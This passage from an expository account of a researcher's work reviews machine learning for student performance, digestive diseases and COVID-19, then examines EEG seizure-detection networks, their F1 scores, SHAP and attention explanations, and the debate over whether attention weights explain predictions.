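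Researchers have increasingly switched from simple statistical formulas to boosting, which typically builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. *Explainable AI in educational data mining* describes one study in which boosting raised accuracy from 0.75 to 0.77. On the programming course, that would mean six more correct predictions out of 300. But teachers can't easily read the resulting model, and researchers often add a post-hoc method such as SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. Rudin's argument for interpretable models seems strong here, because a tutor who has to tell a student that she is likely to fail may well prefer a simple formula that is slightly less accurate.

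*Ensemble machine learning framework with SHAP and LIME for accurate early prediction* covers seventeen studies from 2017 to 2025, in which interpretability and data quality remain problems. All of them used the same public dataset from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. Shared data makes the studies easier to compare, but a model that works for distance learners in Britain may not work for students who attend classes in Meknes.

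There is less evidence on more specific questions. *Machine Learning for Graduation Prediction in Higher Education*, a systematic review from 2026, started with 278 records and kept only 25. Many of the excluded records dealt with dropout or marks rather than graduation. The review also found that researchers had not resolved how universities could use such predictions responsibly.

Csauthors.net, a computer science bibliography site, lists no non-medical papers by Adadi after the 2023 review, though its list is incomplete.

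## Medical research, from literature reviews to seizure detection, 2019–2025

Adadi began publishing on medicine while still in Fez. *Gastroenterology Meets Machine Learning* (Adadi, Adadi and Berrada, 2019) reviewed research that applied machine learning to digestive diseases. The second Adadi, Safae Adadi, worked in the liver and digestive diseases service of the Hassan II University Hospital in Fez. It is unclear whether the two are related.

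They searched the databases Medline and Scopus for articles published up to October 2018 and got 2,768 results. After removing duplicates and irrelevant titles, they read 511 abstracts, then 166 full articles, and kept 88. They accepted only experimental studies that described their data and reported how well their program performed. They also scored each article from 0 to 9 for quality and planned to drop any that scored 3 or less. No article scored that low, so either the earlier steps had already removed the weak studies or the cutoff was too low.

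About 41% of the studies were about the liver. The most common tasks were telling diseases apart, estimating which patients were at greatest risk, and examining images from endoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the digestive tract with a camera. One team used a neural network to predict the chance that a donated liver would survive in a particular recipient. Others trained programs to find bleeding, polyps or hookworms in video from a tiny camera the patient swallows.

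The accuracies ranged from 80% to 99.17%, with the highest coming from a neural network that classified images of colorectal tissue. Adadi and colleagues attached little meaning to these differences because the studies covered different problems and used different data.

### Why few of the programs reached hospitals

Very few of these programs had moved from research settings into clinical use. A program that works on one hospital's records may do worse on patients from another region. Adadi and colleagues wanted tests on outside data, followed by trials that track new patients, but admitted that both are slow and expensive.

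They also blamed a lack of transparency. Doctors find a decision tree easy to follow. A random forest, which combines many such trees, usually predicts better, but nobody can follow its individual trees. The 2019 review repeats the 2018 survey's view that the most accurate models are usually the hardest to explain. It also reports that the researchers behind the 88 studies measured only how well their models predicted, not how interpretable they were.

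The review's abstract lists bias among the main limitations, but its discussion of bias deals mostly with imbalanced data, where one outcome is much rarer than the other, as with the failing students. Adadi and colleagues say little about whether a program might serve some groups of patients worse than others.

They asked who is responsible for a medical error when a black-box system made the diagnosis without a doctor. They hoped that bioethics and regulation would help, but did not propose an answer. In most of the studies they reviewed, the program gives a second opinion and a doctor makes the decision. Responsibility is probably harder to assign when a doctor has to approve a diagnosis she cannot check.

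The last obstacle was a shortage of public medical datasets, which made overfitting more likely. Adadi and colleagues suggested data augmentation and transfer learning, two of the strategies she covered at length in 2021. Her interest in small datasets may well have started with this review. In 2020, she and Berrada published a chapter on explanation in medicine, *Explainable AI for Healthcare*.

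### A review of reviews on COVID-19

By mid-2021 there was so much research on AI and COVID-19 that even the reviews were hard to keep up with. In response, Adadi, Lahmer and Samia Nasiri published an umbrella review (a review of reviews) in 2022. They searched PubMed, Scopus and preprint collections for reviews from December 2019 to June 2021, and kept 45.

This method lets a few people cover a huge literature, but it can exaggerate the evidence. If ten of the 45 reviews discuss the same study of 200 chest scans, anyone who simply counts favourable reviews will count that study ten times.

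Adadi, Lahmer and Nasiri found that within a few months researchers had gone from identifying possible uses of AI to evaluating systems already in use. Medical applications and deep neural networks dominated. Few of the reviews were meta-analyses, which pool the numerical results of separate studies, so most could give no overall estimate of how well the systems worked. They then tried to forecast how the pandemic would change AI research, setting out seven themes that they expected to lead towards more sustainable and responsible systems.

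Another umbrella review from 2022, *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19 Detection in Medical Imaging*, found lower quality, rating the credibility of all 22 reviews it examined as critically low. It covered only diagnosis from medical images, a narrower subject than that of Adadi's team. Still, an umbrella review can't be much more reliable than the reviews in it.

### Detecting seizures

In her next medical project, Adadi worked with Ghita Amrani and Berrada on detecting epileptic seizures. *An explainable hybrid DNN model for seizure vs. Non-seizure classification* (2024) presented a neural network that detects seizures and locates them in the brain. *An Attention Mechanism-Based Interpretable Model for Epileptic Seizure Detection and Localization* (2025) presented a second model. Amrani is the first author of both papers, and Berrada directed her thesis on the same subject. There is no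 record of how the three divided the work.

Both models analyse the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from several electrodes, usually on the scalp. Each channel is a line showing how a voltage changes over time. During a seizure, large groups of nerve cells fire together, and the lines often show a rhythm that grows and spreads. Epilepsy affects more than 50 million people. Specialists still mostly search long recordings for seizures by eye, which Amrani called slow and hard to standardize.

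A nine-year-old boy might spend a day in hospital wearing 20 electrodes and have one seizure, which begins above his left ear. Detection means finding when the seizure happened, localization means finding which part of the brain it came from, and lateralization means finding which side. If drugs don't help him, surgeons may consider removing the tissue where his seizures start, so locating it wrongly could seriously harm him.

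The network in Amrani's thesis combines two types of neural network and is probably close to the hybrid in the 2024 paper. A convolutional network slides small filters over the signals to detect local patterns, such as a sharp spike, and relations between electrodes. A bidirectional long short-term memory network, or BiLSTM, then processes the sequence of patterns forwards and backwards while keeping a running memory. The sequence matters because a single spike may mean little, but spikes that become steadily more regular suggest a seizure. According to *Comprehensive review of machine learning and deep learning techniques*, researchers have adopted such hybrids because either type alone often misses part of the structure of an EEG. The backward pass cannot start until a segment ends, which would slightly delay an alarm at the bedside.

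### What the scores mean

Amrani evaluated her network on three public datasets. The scores below come from her thesis, and either paper may contain different ones.

| Dataset | People in the public dataset | F1 score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT | About two dozen, mostly children | 94% | 92.8% |
| Siena | 14 adults | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| Helsinki | 79 newborns | 87.8% | 86.4% |

The F1 score combines the share of seizures that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. If $TP$ is the number of seizure segments it flags, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of seizure segments it misses, then

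$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

Together, the two scores reveal something about the test data. On CHB-MIT, an accuracy of 92.8% means 72 mistakes in every 1,000 segments. With 72 mistakes, the F1 score can be 94% only if the network correctly flagged about 564 of the 1,000 segments as seizures:

$$\frac{2 \times 564}{2 \times 564 + 72} = 0.94$$

More than half of the test segments must therefore have been seizures. The same calculation gives at least 45% for Siena and 49% for Helsinki. The calculation assumes that Amrani computed F1 for seizures alone, as is usual, rather than averaging it over seizure and non-seizure segments.

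In a real recording, seizures are rare. The boy's day in hospital contains 8,640 ten-second segments, and a two-minute seizure fills only 12 of them. A model that correctly classifies 93% of seizure segments and 93% of non-seizure segments would catch about 11 of the 12 and raise about 604 false alarms. Software can remove many of these by ignoring isolated alarms, but a score from a test with equal numbers of each kind of segment gives little idea of how many would remain.

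Other researchers have found the same problem across the field. *From epilepsy seizures classification to detection* (2024) distinguishes between classifying signals after somebody has separated the seizures from the rest and detecting seizures in unseparated signals. Doctors need detection, but researchers mostly test classification, and the paper reports that automated systems performed significantly differently on the two.

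It also matters whether the test patients appeared in the training data. EEGs vary a lot from person to person, and a network trained on one of a patient's seizures can detect that patient's next one more easily. *A channel-wise attention-based representation learning method for epileptic seizure detection* observes that most existing methods depend on the patient in this way and do badly on unknown cases. Amrani doesn't specify in her published summary whether she tested on new patients or how many patients she used.

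The summary has no comparison with rival models either. *Comprehensive review of machine learning and deep learning techniques* lists another model that combines a convolutional network and a BiLSTM, with 98.43% accuracy on CHB-MIT, more than five points above Amrani's. The team behind that model filtered and transformed the signals first, while Amrani kept such preparation to a minimum. The gap is hard to interpret without information on how each team chose its patients and segments.

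Amrani wrote that her work opens the way to realistic use in hospitals. Three datasets covering newborns, children and adults are a better start than one, but by the standard that Adadi and colleagues set in 2019, the network would still need a trial on new patients.

### Explaining a detected seizure

Amrani explained the network's predictions in two ways. One was SHAP, the post-hoc method that divides a prediction among its inputs. Suppose the boy has only two electrodes, and the network gives a seizure score of 0.10 with neither signal, 0.60 with only the left, 0.20 with only the right, and 0.90 with both. Adding the left signal raises the score by 0.50 if it comes first and by 0.70 if it comes second, so SHAP gives it the average, 0.60. The right signal gets 0.20 by the same calculation. The two shares add up to the full rise of 0.80, and the larger one points to the left side of the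 brain as the location of the seizure.

Twenty electrodes give more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the shares. They also have to replace missing signals with something else, so the network processes artificial recordings unlike any it was trained on, which can distort the result.

Her other method was attention, which is part of the network itself. An attention mechanism gives each piece of the recording, such as an electrode or a moment, a relevance score $s_i$. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

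$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

During training, the network learns how to score each electrode. It converts the scores into weights, so three electrodes with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It then multiplies its internal description of each electrode by the weight and bases its prediction on the sum. Because the network already calculates these weights, a doctor can inspect them without running a separate program. *Channel-wise attention* used such weights to show how much each lobe of the brain contributed to different types of seizure.

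The title of the 2025 paper calls the model "interpretable", using the word more loosely than the 2018 survey does in its "intrinsically interpretable" category. The use is looser because attention weights show only one step inside the network, and the rest is still as hard to follow.

Amrani checked both methods against clinicians' reference annotations and reported strong agreement and precise localization. This is better evidence than a few brain images, though her summary gives no figure for the agreement. In *Self-Supervised Graph Neural Networks for Improved Electroencephalographic Seizure Analysis* (2021), researchers had already noted that earlier studies had no quantitative way to assess how well a model localizes seizures, and they proposed one.

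### Whether attention is an explanation

A large attention weight doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the prediction. Suppose the boy's left electrode has a weight of 0.9 and the right one 0.1, and that at full weight the left one's description would add 0.1 to the network's raw seizure score and the right one's would add 5. Their actual contributions are then 0.09 and 0.5, so the right electrode affected the score more despite its smaller weight. Earlier layers may also have mixed the signals, so the "left" description may already contain information from the right.

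In 2019 the computer scientists Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested the attention weights in models that classify text. They found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that substituting very different weights often gave almost the same prediction.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year that a second set of weights doesn't make the first one wrong, because a prediction can have more than one reasonable explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had picked the substitute weights separately for each case, without showing that a trained model would produce them. In their own stricter tests, the results depended on the task.

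Seizure researchers have an advantage in this dispute because they can compare the weights with a specialist's judgement of where the seizure was. If the two regularly agree, the weights are useful for localization, whatever else they mean. But agreement doesn't prove that the network is detecting the seizure's brain activity. Electrodes near the temples also pick up the jaw muscles, so if the boy clenches his jaw during seizures, the network might learn to detect muscle noise instead. Its attention would still fall on electrodes that a neurologist would choose, but it might raise false alarms when he chews.

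One test is to blank out the electrodes with the largest attention weights and see whether the seizure score falls more than when others are blanked out. SHAP works similarly, measuring how the output changes when signals are missing. Amrani found that attention and SHAP both matched the clinical annotations closely, so they probably matched each other too, which answers part of Jain and Wallace's objection. Neither method would expose the muscle noise, because it comes from the same electrodes as the seizure. Amrani did not report a trial in which neurologists used the explanations to catch the network's mistakes, the kind of test the 2018 survey ranked most realistic.

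### Pre-training on unlabelled recordings

For the self-supervised pre-training, Amrani altered unlabelled recordings to imitate natural variation in the body while preserving the basic structure of the signal.

In a common version of this technique, a program takes a ten-second segment and makes two altered copies, perhaps one with weaker signals and one with added noise. It trains the network to give these two copies similar internal descriptions and to give copies of other segments different ones. The network learns to ignore the alterations and register whatever else distinguishes a segment. It then learns from specialists' labels which of these patterns are seizures.

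As with the photographs of olive leaves, somebody has to know which changes are safe. Swapping the left and right electrodes would teach the network to ignore which side of the brain a signal comes from, information it needs for lateralization. The 2021 graph network avoids this risk by learning to predict the next stretch of the recording instead.

With only 30% of the labelled recordings, Amrani's network lost at most about four points for the children and adults, and at most about six for the newborns. But her summary doesn't include the network's results with the same 30% and no pre-training. If those were almost as good, the other labels were mostly unnecessary and pre-training contributed little to the result.
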